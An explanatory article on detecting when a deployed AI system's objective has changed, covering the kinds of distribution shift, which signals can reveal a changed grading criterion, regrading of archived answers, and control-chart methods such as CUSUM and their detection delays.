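# Detecting that the objective has changed after an AI system is deployed

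## What it means for a deployed system's objective to change

A deployed AI system is one that people use for real work, such as an assistant that answers customers' requests or a model that flags suspicious moles in photographs. Its objective is the criterion by which its outputs or actions count as successful. Developers settle on some version of that criterion while they build the system, usually by collecting examples people have marked right or wrong. The criterion can change after deployment. For example, the company that runs the assistant may decide that every answer about a return must mention the refund policy. Some replies that used to pass will then fail, even though customers ask the same questions as before.

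Whoever oversees a deployed system wants to notice a change in its objective soon, and to know that the objective changed rather than the questions the system receives. Research on data that change over time goes back to the 1980s, mostly under the name "concept drift". Its standard definitions group a changed objective with a change in the world, though the two can require different repairs.

### Inputs, outcomes and the kinds of shift

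X denotes the input (a request, a photograph, a loan application) and Y denotes the outcome. The overseer usually sees Y as an outcome label, which is the recorded verdict on a case, such as acceptable or not, or repaid or not. P(X), the mix of inputs, is how often each kind of case occurs. P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X, is how likely each outcome is for a given kind of case. Their product is the joint distribution of the data, P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X), so any change in that distribution must involve a change in P(X), P(Y|X), or both.

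Input drift means that P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Concept shift means that P(Y|X) changes. In *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) call the first "virtual" drift and the second "real" drift, and they stress that real drift can occur even when P(X) does not change.

| Type of shift | What changes | Other names | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift | The mix of inputs | Covariate shift, virtual drift, population shift | A clinic starts to see older patients |
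| Label shift | How common each outcome is | Prior probability shift, prevalence shift | Flu season |
| Conditional shift | How cases with a given outcome look | Manifestation shift | A new strain causes other symptoms |
| Acquisition shift | How the input records the same reality | Domain shift | A hospital buys a new scanner |
| Concept shift | The relation of outcome to input | Real drift, concept drift | Any cause that alters the verdict to expect on a given input |
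| Objective change | The verdict on the same output to the same input | Annotation shift, class definition change | A medical body redefines a disease |

These types overlap. Suppose that 80% of patients with flu cough and 10% of other patients do. If 2% of a doctor's patients have flu, then 14% of those who cough have it. If flu season raises that 2% to 10%, then 47% of those who cough have it. This is label shift, and it changes P(Y|X), here the probability of flu given a cough, even though the disease and its definition stay the same.

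Authors also use these names inconsistently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues collected the definitions in use for *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), and found one paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X), the reverse of what most authors mean. Some authors used concept shift to mean any change in P(Y|X), and others used it only for a change in the definitions of the classes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term for cases where P(X) does not change. Gama and colleagues drop that condition, which suits deployed systems better because the distribution of their inputs seldom stays the same.

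### A changed world and a changed criterion

In late 2021 the Omicron variant of the coronavirus displaced Delta in the United Kingdom. Vihta, Pouwels and colleagues (2022), in *Omicron-Associated Changes in Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 (SARS-CoV-2) Symptoms*, tracked the change in a national household survey that tested people on a schedule, whether or not they felt ill. Loss of smell accompanied 45% of symptomatic infections on 17 October 2021, near the peak of Delta, and 13% on 2 January 2022, near the peak of Omicron's first form. The survey defined an infection as a positive PCR test on both dates, but the change in the virus had altered the relation between the input (symptoms) and the outcome (infection), so a working sense of smell was now much weaker evidence against infection.

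Obesity is an example of the other case. Doctors have long defined it by body mass index (BMI), which is weight divided by the square of height. In 2025, a commission of 58 experts convened by the journal *The Lancet* proposed a definition that also uses waist measurements and body fat. In *Beyond BMI*, Hwang and Laiteerapong (2026) applied both definitions to the same survey of American adults from 2021–2023. They found that 42.9% had obesity by BMI and 61.0% by the new criteria. The increase came from the change in definition, not from weight gain. The new definition added about 45 million people whose BMI counts as normal or overweight.

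The same data also show a change in the world. Under the fixed BMI rule, the share of Americans with obesity rose from 31.3% in 1999–2004 to 42.9% in 2021–2023. This is input drift, because the population grew heavier while the rule for classifying people stayed the same. Someone who saw only the percentages would see one rise of 11.6 points and another of 18.1, and could not tell that the first came from a change in Americans' weight and the second from a committee's decision.

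The objective has changed if the same output to the same input now has a different value, even though the facts of the case are the same. For example, an assistant that correctly names the head of government will be wrong if it gives the same answer to the same question after a handover. This is concept shift without objective change, because the facts have changed but the criterion is still "name the person in office".

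Verdicts on a given kind of request can also shift because the system itself has changed. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of how people grade the output of language models, points out that a provider can replace the model behind an interface. The verdicts may then change because the answers differ, even though the world and the criterion have stayed the same.

Medical imaging has the clearest terms for these distinctions. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) use "annotation shift" for a change in class definitions, where annotators would label the same image differently, and "manifestation shift" for a change in how a disease shows itself in the body. Annotation shift may require experts to recalibrate the labels or redo some of them. Relabelling would not fix manifestation shift, because the old labels were right, and Castro and colleagues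 hold that nothing corrects it without strong assumptions about what changed. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) similarly attributes concept shift to new diagnostic criteria, guidelines or outcome definitions, and conditional shift to differences in how diseases appear. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* also ties concept shift to labels whose definitions can change, such as job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness.

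Other authors use the broad sense. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists both new medical guidelines and newly emerged confounding variables as causes of concept drift. This is correct by the formula, since both change P(Y|X). But a detector built to the formula will go off for either one, and a hospital will not know from the alarm alone whether to read the new guideline or look for the confounder.

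### Four ways in which an objective changes

What people want from a system can change after it is deployed. Gama and colleagues describe a reader of real-estate news who is looking for an apartment, so articles on dwelling houses are relevant and articles on holiday homes are not. After the reader buys a house and starts to plan a holiday, the articles on holiday homes become relevant and those on dwelling houses stop being relevant. If the site had instead hired an editor with a different style, only the inputs would have changed. A reader's interests can also change gradually. The reader may keep returning to the old interest for a while, in which case there is no single date from which to measure the delay in detecting the change.

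People who grade a system's outputs often revise their criteria as they work, much as teachers adjust a marking scheme after reading more of the essays. *Who Validates the Validators?* calls this "criteria drift." *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports something similar and raises the question of how much of the drift is genuine and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs being graded. This matters for detection because the overseer cannot treat a change in outputs and a change in criteria as independent. If a run of badly formatted answers leads graders to start marking down formatting, the change in outputs has caused the change in criteria.

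Somebody may also rewrite a rule or a definition. On 12 February 2020, China widened its definition of a COVID-19 case to include mild cases that doctors had diagnosed clinically, and the count rose by more than 15,000 in a single day, according to *Review of Burden, Clinical Definitions, and Management of COVID-19 Cases*. Such changes are abrupt and tend to come with a document. An overseer who reads the document doesn't need a detector, but somebody still has to work out which system it affects.

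The operator may also give the system a new target. In another example from Gama and colleagues, a credit analyst surveys news about meat prices and then suddenly has to survey public transport. Even if the analyst's taste in articles hasn't changed, a filter tuned to the old assignment now delivers the wrong articles.

In the last of the four routes, a proxy (a measure that stands in for the real goal) stops tracking that goal. A clinic might score a triage tool by the share of people with loss of smell whom it sends for a coronavirus test. A tool that sent exactly those people would have had a perfect score in both October 2021 and January 2022. On the figures of Vihta and colleagues, it would have found 45% of symptomatic infections in October and 13% in January. This case fits the definition of objective change loosely, because the clinic's ultimate goal has stayed the same, but a recorded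 success now contributes less to that goal. This route is also the hardest of the four to detect from outcome labels, because the fault is in the labels.

One kind of change in an objective can lead to another. *Implications of a New Obesity Definition Among the All of Us Cohort* notes that BMI is an imprecise proxy for body fat. At least 76 professional organizations have endorsed a new definition of obesity that is meant to improve on it.

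### One failure rate with two explanations

Take an assistant that handles two kinds of request. Routine requests make up 80% of the total, and graders reject 5% of the answers to them. Hard requests make up the other 20%, and graders reject 30% of those answers. The overall failure rate is the average of the two group rates, weighted by the case mix (the proportions of easy and hard cases):

0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 30% = 4% + 6% = 10%.

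If the case mix shifts to 60% routine and 40% hard while the graders and the assistant behave as before, the overall rejection rate becomes 0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 30% = 15%. If the mix instead stays at 80% routine and 20% hard, but the company tightens its criterion so that graders reject 10% of routine answers and 35% of hard ones, the overall rate is also 0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 35% = 15%.

| Per 1,000 requests | Routine: failures / requests | Hard: failures / requests | All failures |
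|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 / 800 | 60 / 200 | 100 |
| More hard requests | 30 / 600 | 120 / 400 | 150 |
| Tighter criterion | 80 / 800 | 70 / 200 | 150 |

A manager who watches only the last column cannot tell which of the two explanations is right, and could miss a change altogether. If the company tightened the criterion just as the hard requests stopped coming, the overall rate would stay at 10%, the new rate for routine requests. Dolin and colleagues warn of the same weakness in clinical monitoring, where an average can hide a decline in one group of patients.

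Splitting the failures by group distinguishes the two explanations in this example, but it shows the overseer only that P(Y|X) has changed, not that the objective has. Group rates of 10% and 35% would also appear if the assistant had become worse, or if the facts behind its answers had gone out of date.

The remedy depends on which change occurred. If more hard requests are arriving, the assistant still answers any given request as well as before, and the company might send some of the hard ones to staff or collect more examples of them. If the criterion is tighter, the assistant needs new instructions or new training, and the old verdicts have become misleading because they include answers marked acceptable that graders would now reject.

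Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measured the effect of confusing a change in the inputs with a change in the rule linking them to outcomes. In simulated data streams where the rule changed, retraining the model raised its accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. Where only the inputs changed, retraining after every alarm used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%. Oda adds a third diagnosis for cases where old and new inputs barely overlap, as when an assistant that has only seen English receives Japanese. The existing data then can't show whether the relation between input and outcome has held, so the sensible response is to collect more. This classification is useful, but its "retrain" category doesn't distinguish a changed world from a changed criterion.

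### False alarms, run length and delay

A monitor compares recent cases with a reference period, which is past data treated as normal, and raises an alarm when the difference passes some threshold. A false alarm is one raised when nothing has changed, and the average run length is the mean number of cases before a false alarm. Detection delay is the number of cases between a change and the alarm it causes. A good monitor has a long average run length and a short detection delay.

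Suppose graders judge 1,000 of the assistant's answers a day. An average run length of 20,000 cases then means a false alarm about every 20 days, though any given one may come much sooner or later. A detection delay of 500 cases lasts half a day, and if the failure rate has risen from 10% to 15%, those cases include 25 extra failures. If graders see only one answer in fifty, the assistant answers 25,000 requests in the time it takes to judge 500, with 1,250 extra failures.

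Detecting real changes quickly conflicts with avoiding false alarms, because a lower threshold catches a real change sooner but also reacts more often to ordinary bad luck. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) gives the usual order of priorities, which is to limit false alarms first and then minimize the average time to detection. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, explain why operators need to choose the rate of false alarms and not merely cap it. In their example, a model that identifies skin lesions, someone must investigate each alarm by hand, so too many alarms waste staff time. But a monitor whose false alarm rate is far below the acceptable level is less sensitive to real changes than it could be.

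For an overseer who is looking for a changed objective, an alarm can also be wrong because it detected some other change. When the assistant's case mix moves to 60/40, a monitor on the overall failure rate should eventually go off. This usually counts as a correct detection because something did change, but it is a false alarm if the overseer wants to know whether the company's criterion has moved.

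## Which signals can reveal a changed objective

Some monitors log only the requests that reach a system, others also log graders' verdicts, and a few send old answers back to be graded again. A change is identifiable from a record if, with enough data, the record would differ from one made when nothing had changed. A changed objective is not identifiable from some common records, even if more of the same data is collected.

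### Inputs without verdicts

A monitor that sees every request to the customer-service assistant and every reply, but no verdicts, can detect a changed criterion only by luck if the requests stay the same. Suppose the company adopts its refund-policy rule on 1 March, and customers, who don't know about it, keep asking the same questions. The requests have the same distribution P(X) as they would without the new rule. The replies depend only on the requests, so their distribution is the same too. An alarm rule that uses only these data must therefore have the same chance of going off by the end of March whether or not the criterion has changed. If that chance is 5% without the change, it is also 5% with it.

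Cobb and Van Looveren say that a change confined to P(Y|X) cannot be identified without labels. They add that labels are usually missing when monitoring requires them, because an operator who already had the labels would not need the model's predictions.

Better detectors of input drift have the same limitation. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) train new classifiers to agree with the deployed one on its training data and to disagree with it as often as possible on recent inputs. If they disagree with it much more often than similar classifiers do on unseen inputs from the training distribution, the recent inputs probably lie outside the range that the training data cover. The method can work with as few as ten recent cases. But it assumes that P(Y|X) is fixed, so more cases would not help it detect the refund rule.

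Ginsberg and colleagues say that input drift is the only kind of shift anyone can identify without true labels. Cobb and Van Looveren are rightly less strict. If flu becomes more common and flu patients cough as often as before, a model that predicts flu from symptoms will predict it more often, which reveals the label shift without test results. This works only under the assumption that flu patients' symptoms haven't changed.

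A changed objective can also show up in the inputs if it alters what people ask for. The reader of real-estate news who has bought a house will probably start searching for holiday homes, and a monitor on searches may raise an alarm. It would raise the same alarm if the site had simply gained new readers who were planning holidays.

### Verdicts on recent cases

Many early drift detectors compare a model's average error on recent cases with its average error in the reference period. This comparison can reveal a change in the criterion if the verdicts follow the new one. It cannot identify the cause of an increase in error, such as the assistant's rise from 10% to 15%.

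Comparing outcomes at equal inputs works better, as it did when requests were split into routine and hard. But the inputs have to be equal in every way that affects the verdict, and inputs in the same broad group may not be. Suppose half of the assistant's hard requests are billing disputes, with a rejection rate of 20%, and half are legal questions, with a rate of 40%. The rate for hard requests is then 30%. If legal questions grow to three quarters of the group, the rate becomes 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 40% = 35%. The tighter criterion produced the same rise, but this one comes entirely from input drift within the group.

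Cobb and Van Looveren describe a more flexible comparison in which the operator names a context variable, such as the time of day for a camera that photographs animals. The detector then flags only differences that the change in context cannot explain. It still needs old and new cases with comparable contexts, so it cannot help when old and new inputs barely overlap. The system's own decisions can also bias the comparison. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

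Even a perfect comparison at equal inputs cannot distinguish a change in the criterion from a change in the world. It also detects a changed criterion only if the verdicts reflect the new one. Many operators use an automatic grader, often a second language model with written instructions. If the company adopts the refund rule and nobody updates those instructions, the grader will keep passing replies that omit the policy, and the recorded failure rate will stay at 10% even if the rate by the company's own standard is now 15%. Human graders working from an old rubric (a written marking guide) produce the same result.

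The two-worlds argument applies here too. The recorded verdicts depend on the requests, the replies and the old rubric, none of which has changed, so they can't reveal the new rule. To detect it, the overseer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the old rubric, such as complaints, new verdicts from whoever sets the criterion, or goals inferred from users' choices.

### The five parts of an agent's step

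An agent, such as a warehouse robot, acts repeatedly, and each action affects the situation it faces next. Inputs and outcomes are then too coarse a division. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split a single step into five parts. The world is in a state s, the agent receives an observation o, it takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a reward r. The joint distribution is

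p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) × p(o|s) × p(a|s, o) × p(s′|s, a) × p(r|s, a, s′).

| Part | Factor | How it might change for a warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | p(s), at the start of a run | Staff park the robot at another dock |
| Observation mechanism | p(o\|s) | Dust settles on the camera |
| Policy implementation | p(a\|s, o) | Engineers compress the control software, and rounding alters some actions |
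| Transition dynamics | p(s′\|s, a) | The wheels slip on a newly waxed floor |
| Reward mechanism | p(r\|s, a, s′) | The warehouse starts to score careful handling instead of speed |

When the reward mechanism, p(r|s, a, s′), shifts, the same action in the same state with the same result earns a different reward. In agent terms, this is a change in the objective, with one exception. A broken sensor that miscounts deliveries would also change p(r|s, a, s′), even though the warehouse's objective is still the same.

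Wibowo and colleagues define a shift as a change in the mechanism that produces the data, not just a change in the data. When obstacles move one cell at every step under a fixed rule, the agent sees something new each time but nothing has shifted, whereas the transition dynamics do shift if the obstacles start to move two cells. Learning doesn't count as a shift. A robot that finds a shorter route will visit different places and collect more reward, so a monitor that watches only total reward may go off because the robot has improved.

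Each part generates a different variable, so changes in several parts cannot cancel out in the full joint distribution, as long as they affect situations that actually occur. With enough data on all five variables, someone could in principle check each part separately for changes. But the true state is often hidden, and then changes can cancel out. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and its camera shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera is mirrored. The agent sees "left" 70% of the time in both periods.

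In a similar example, a faulty camera looks like a changed objective. Suppose the robot starts on the left or the right with equal probability and receives a reward of 1 on the left and 0 on the right. If the camera becomes mirrored, the robot will receive 0 whenever it sees "left" and 1 whenever it sees "right". If the camera is fine but the warehouse's rewards for the two sides are swapped, the robot will receive the same rewards for the same observations, so a log of observations and rewards cannot distinguish the two cases. As Wibowo and colleagues point out for their own example, movement can help, because a robot with a mirrored camera appears to go right when it drives left.

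Wibowo and colleagues knew which part had changed in their experiments because they had changed it themselves. Using the data to identify which part has changed remains an open problem, which they leave to future research. For now, a fall in an agent's reward is poor evidence that its objective has changed unless the overseer can rule out changes in the other four parts with separate checks, such as cleaning the camera.

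### Changes the agent never encounters

Some changes leave no evidence even in a complete log. In *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, Nguyen and Huynh (2026) study machines in which a part has failed without affecting the current job, such as a robot arm with a weak wrist motor whose current task does not use the wrist. They call a change dormant if the agent's current policy (its rule for choosing actions) produces the same distribution of trajectories with or without the change. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions.

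A change is certain to be dormant if it affects only state-action pairs that the policy has zero probability of reaching. The probability of a trajectory is the product, over its steps, of the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the world then moves to the next state. The change does not affect the first probability, and it alters the second only for pairs that never occur. Every trajectory the agent can produce therefore has the same probability with and without the change.

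Any statistic computed from the log therefore has the same expected value in both cases. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence the data provide on average for one hypothesis over another, is exactly zero. For example, if the fault multiplies every command to the wrist motor by 0.5 and the policy always sends the command 0, the motor receives 0 either way. A more sensitive test or a longer log would not help. Nguyen and Huynh instead have the agent carry out short diagnostic movements, each aimed at one mechanism, and compare the response with what they would expect from a healthy machine and from a faulty one.

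That result covers only changes in dynamics. Extending it to reward is an inference, but the same argument supports it. Including reward adds a third factor to each step, the probability of the reward given the state, the action and the next state. If the reward has changed only for transitions that the policy never produces, this factor is also unchanged on every trajectory that occurs, and the log contains no information about the new objective.

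For example, a company may forbid its assistant to grant refunds, so the assistant passes every request to staff. The company then decides that the assistant may grant refunds of up to $50, although passing requests on is still acceptable. No verdict changes, because the assistant never grants a refund. Its failure rate stays the same, while customers wait for staff to grant small refunds that the assistant could have granted at once. Changes that relax a prohibition are especially likely to be dormant, since a well-behaved system keeps avoiding what used to be forbidden.

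If the probability of the relevant action is small but not zero, evidence arrives slowly. For example, if the assistant grants a refund in one reply out of 1,000 and graders see one reply in 50, they will judge a granted refund about once in every 50,000 replies. Forced exploration, in which an agent sometimes tries actions it would not otherwise choose, produces such evidence faster. With text, an easier option is to show graders replies that the assistant has not sent to anyone, including replies that an earlier version wrote.

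### Grading old answers again

An archive of old answers makes it possible to separate a changed criterion from most other changes. The overseer keeps a random sample of answers with their original verdicts, and later asks the current graders to judge them again without seeing those verdicts. Suppose the archive holds 400 of the assistant's answers:

| | Pass now | Fail now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
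| Passed originally | 332 | 28 | 360 |
| Failed originally | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 340 | 60 | 400 |

The failure rate has risen from 10% to 15% on identical answers. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no verdicts, uses only the 36 answers whose verdict changed. If the graders were no stricter than before, each of these would be equally likely to have gone either way. The test statistic is

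z = (28 − 8) / √(28 + 8) = 20 / 6 ≈ 3.3,

and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 800 trials.

Neither input drift nor a new model behind the assistant can explain the result, because the archived requests and replies are unchanged. Changes in the world can still affect the grades. An old answer that names the previous head of government was right when the assistant gave it, but a grader who uses today's facts will mark it wrong. The graders therefore need the date of each answer and the facts from that date.

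The overseer can also use the 28 answers that now fail to work out what changed, for example if most of them are about returns and omit the refund policy.

### Precedents in testing and medicine

Educational testers have for decades used this method, which they call trend scoring, to detect rater drift, a change in how graders apply the marking scheme. NCES, the US government's centre for education statistics, uses it in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a recurring test of American schoolchildren. Current scorers regrade a pool of answers from an earlier assessment, and staff compare the two sets of scores for each question. The two gradings can be years apart. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* covers nine-year-olds' reading answers from 2012 that scorers regraded in 2020.

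Two graders may disagree about an answer even when the criterion hasn't changed, so NCES also measures this baseline disagreement by having a second scorer regrade some of each year's answers. For large assessments, about 1,000 of 20,000 answers to a question are regraded. NCES generally wants agreement across years to be within 8 percent of the earlier same-year agreement for questions with two or three score points, and within 10 percent for questions with four to six.

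That tolerance is too loose to catch the change in the assistant's archive. Suppose that when the answers were new, a second grader changed 8 of the 360 passes to fails and 8 of the 40 fails to passes. Agreement was 96% then and is 91% now, a drop of 5 points, which is within the 8-point tolerance. NCES also checks Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance and should exceed 0.7 for simple questions. In the assistant's archive, kappa falls from 0.78 to 0.59, so this check would prompt an investigation.

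McNemar's test has the opposite weakness, because it responds only to a net change in strictness. If the company replaced one requirement with another and 18 verdicts changed in each direction, z would be 0. The total of 36 changed verdicts, compared with the usual 16, would still indicate that the criterion had changed.

Scorers can agree closely over time when the marking scheme is clear. For fourth-grade mathematics, TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center's *TIMSS 2019 Trend Scoring Reliability for Human Scored Items* gives an international average of 97% exact agreement. Agreement is harder to reach on open-ended answers, and NCES considers 60% acceptable for a complex writing task with six score points. That much disagreement could easily mask a moderate change in the criterion.

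The choice of old answers can make graders look more lenient than they are. Failures are rare in the assistant's archive, so an overseer might pick 200 passes and 200 fails to have more failures to study. Even if the criterion stayed the same, the ordinary disagreement between graders described above would turn about 4 of the passes into fails and about 40 of the fails into passes. McNemar's z would be about −5.3, and the overseer would wrongly conclude that the graders had become far more lenient. This happens because the sample contains too many answers that one grader happened to fail.

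*Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) shows by direct calculation that this kind of selection distorts both average scores and rates of agreement. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) reports simulations of 78,750 combinations of conditions, with 1,000 data sets for each. Paired tests raised far too many false alarms when the old answers came in equal numbers from every score level, but the false alarm rate was under control when the answers were drawn in proportion to the original score distribution.

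Donoghue and Sgammato recommend a comparison that works under either sampling plan. It groups old answers by the score the first grader gave them, compares the scores a second grader gave at the time with the scores graders give now within each group, and combines the results. In the simulations, the best version had a false alarm rate of about 2% under both sampling plans and detected 79% of real changes on average, across samples of 50 to 1,000 answers. For the assistant, the comparison would show that graders still overturn 8 of the 40 old fails, as before, but now overturn 28 of the 360 old passes instead of 8. The method requires some double grading from the start, which an operator cannot add afterwards. Donoghue and Sgammato note that the same issues arise when one automated scoring engine replaces another, even if the new engine is an improved version of the old, so an operator who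 updates an automatic grader should run the same check.

An example from medicine is the Gleason score, which pathologists use to grade how aggressive a prostate cancer looks under the microscope. UConn Health describes a study in which a pathologist who did not know the original scores regraded 1,858 old biopsy specimens by contemporary standards. About 55% received a higher score than before, and the average rose from 5.95 to 6.8. Sicker patients cannot explain the rise, because the tissue was the same. One unusually strict reader is also an unlikely explanation, because two other pathologists who read samples of the slides gave higher scores too. According to Urology Times' *Decade long Gleason shift may influence study conclusions*, the slides came from men diagnosed between 1990 and 1992. Dr Albertsen, who presented the study, advised anyone comparing new patients with old ones to have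 the old slides read again "because the yardstick has changed". He suggested that pathologists may have become reluctant to give low scores because examining the whole tumour after surgery often led to a higher one, which would mean that the criterion changed without anyone rewriting it.

### Where the archive is no help

Regrading works only when the outcome is a judgement. Whether a borrower repaid a loan from 2019 is a fact, so no one can grade it again. If the bank decides to count only loans repaid on time, it has to know this new definition before it can recalculate the old outcomes from the payment dates. The bank can therefore use the archive to measure the effect of a change it already knows about, but not to discover one.

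Regrading an archive also reveals only the criterion that the current graders apply. If they still use the old rubric, or an automatic grader still has its old instructions, the verdicts will not change. They will also stay the same when a proxy stops tracking its goal. The clinic that scores its triage tool on loss of smell would give the old decisions the same marks after Omicron as before. Conversely, the verdicts may change because new graders were trained to be stricter, even though the company's policy is the same. The overseer then has to ask the company which standard it wants.

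The table sets the signals against three types of change, assuming that the overseer has enough data.

| Signal | Input drift | Changed world, same criterion | Changed criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs alone | Visible | Invisible unless the inputs also change | Invisible unless people change what they ask for |
| Overall failure rate | Visible if the share of hard cases changes | Visible if the rate changes, but the cause is unclear | Visible if the rate changes, but the cause is unclear |
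| Failure rate at equal inputs | No effect if the inputs are truly comparable; no answer if old and new inputs barely overlap | Visible | Visible, but looks like a changed world |
| Verdicts under an old rubric or from an unrevised grader | Visible in the overall rate | Visible if the grader has the new facts | Invisible |
| Rewards an agent earns under a fixed policy | Visible if it affects reward | Visible if the agent encounters it and it affects reward | Invisible if the agent never does what the change affects; otherwise hard to tell from other causes |
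| Archive graded again | No effect | No effect if graders use the facts of the time | Visible if graders apply the new criterion; not available for events such as repayment |

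## How quickly a change can be detected

In the 1920s, manufacturers wanted to detect quickly when a machine had gone out of adjustment, but every false alarm stopped the production line unnecessarily. The theory that grew out of their work gives the shortest detection delay a monitor can achieve for a given average run length (the average time before a false alarm). The theory applies to graders' verdicts as well as to machine parts.

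### Three charts from the factory

Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Labs, devised the first control chart in 1924. It plots each new measurement and raises an alarm if the measurement lies more than three standard deviations from the reference mean. If nothing has changed and the measurements follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, 99.73% of them fall inside these limits, so the average run length is 1/0.0027, or about 370 measurements. Each alarm depends only on the latest measurement, so a small shift can last a long time before a measurement crosses a limit.

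The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, gives the past some weight. After the nth measurement xₙ, the new average is

zₙ = λxₙ + (1 − λ)zₙ₋₁.

With λ = 0.2, the newest measurement has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%.

E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge introduced CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", in 1954. A CUSUM chart adds up evidence for a change, never falls below zero, and raises an alarm at a threshold h. To look for an increase, let yₙ be the number of standard deviations by which the nth measurement exceeds the reference mean. Then

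Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + yₙ − k).

The allowance k pulls the sum towards zero while nothing has changed. A second sum, built the same way, looks for decreases.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through 15 simulated measurements with a reference mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. From the eighth measurement on, the true mean is about 56.5. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the CUSUM at that measurement is 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 = 1.59, and it continues as follows:

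| Measurement | Value | yₙ | CUSUM (alarm at 5) | EWMA (alarm at about 54.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 51.0 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 | 52.7 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 | 54.1 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 | 55.1 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 | 55.2 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 | 55.6 |

The EWMA chart raises an alarm at the tenth measurement and the CUSUM chart at the twelfth. The Shewhart chart, which has an upper limit of 65, raises no alarm during the 15 measurements.

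One series shows little about average performance, so the chapter also calculates the average number of measurements before an alarm:

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Shewhart | EWMA (λ = 0.2) | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average run length) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

For a shift of one standard deviation, Shewhart's chart takes four times as long as the other two, even though it raises more false alarms. With limits wide enough for an average run length of 465, it would need about 52 measurements instead of 44. It is faster only for very large shifts. According to the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), it has the best chance, for a given false alarm rate, of catching a change at the case where it happens. This is useful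 if a change makes most answers fail at once, but not if it adds a few failures per hundred.

A CUSUM can start partway to its alarm threshold, which is useful when an operator has just updated a system and suspects a change. Starting halfway to the threshold cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 to 6.35 measurements. The average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430 measurements.

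### Evidence per case

Verdicts of pass and fail are not bell-shaped, but a CUSUM can use any kind of data if the overseer specifies two distributions: f₀ for cases before the change and f₁ for cases after it. The chart then adds the log-likelihood ratio of each case, which compares how probable the observed result is under the two:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln[f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ)]).

Suppose the overseer of the customer-service assistant wants to detect a rise in its failure rate from 10% to 15%. A failure adds ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.405 to the sum, and a pass adds ln(0.85/0.90) = −0.057. If the first five verdicts are pass, fail, pass, pass, fail, the sum goes 0, 0.405, 0.348, 0.291, 0.697. The factory version is a special case. For normal data and a target shift of one standard deviation, the log-likelihood ratio is y − 0.5, which is why Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, sets k to half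 the shift the chart should detect. Hospitals use a version in which the expected failure rate varies by patient.

The average step after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀. For the assistant it is

D = 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.10) + 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.90) ≈ 0.0608 − 0.0486 = 0.0122.

D is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Before the change, the average step is −0.0109, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. After the change, the sum rises by an average of D = 0.0122 per case, so the number of cases it needs to reach a threshold is roughly the threshold divided by D.

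### The best possible delay

*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no monitor has the shortest average delay for every possible date of change if the only limit on false alarms is a minimum average run length. Some monitors do better on early changes and others on late ones. In 1971 Lorden therefore proposed comparing monitors by their worst case, the average delay when the change comes at the worst possible date, after the worst possible sequence of earlier cases. For a CUSUM, the worst moment is one when the sum is at zero.

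Lorden proved that, as the required average run length γ grows, the smallest achievable worst-case delay approaches

ln(γ)/D,

and that CUSUM achieves it. Half of the proof is easy to follow. Imagine that a new test starts at every case, adds up log-likelihood ratios from there on, and goes off if its total reaches ln(10,000). If nothing ever changes, each test has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever going off. Lorden showed that the average wait for the first alarm from any of them is then at least 10,000 cases. If a change does come, the test that starts at that moment needs about ln(10,000)/D cases, and the first alarm comes no later than that. The CUSUM always equals the highest total among these tests (or zero), so both results apply to it. The harder half of the proof shows that no other monitor can do better in the limit.

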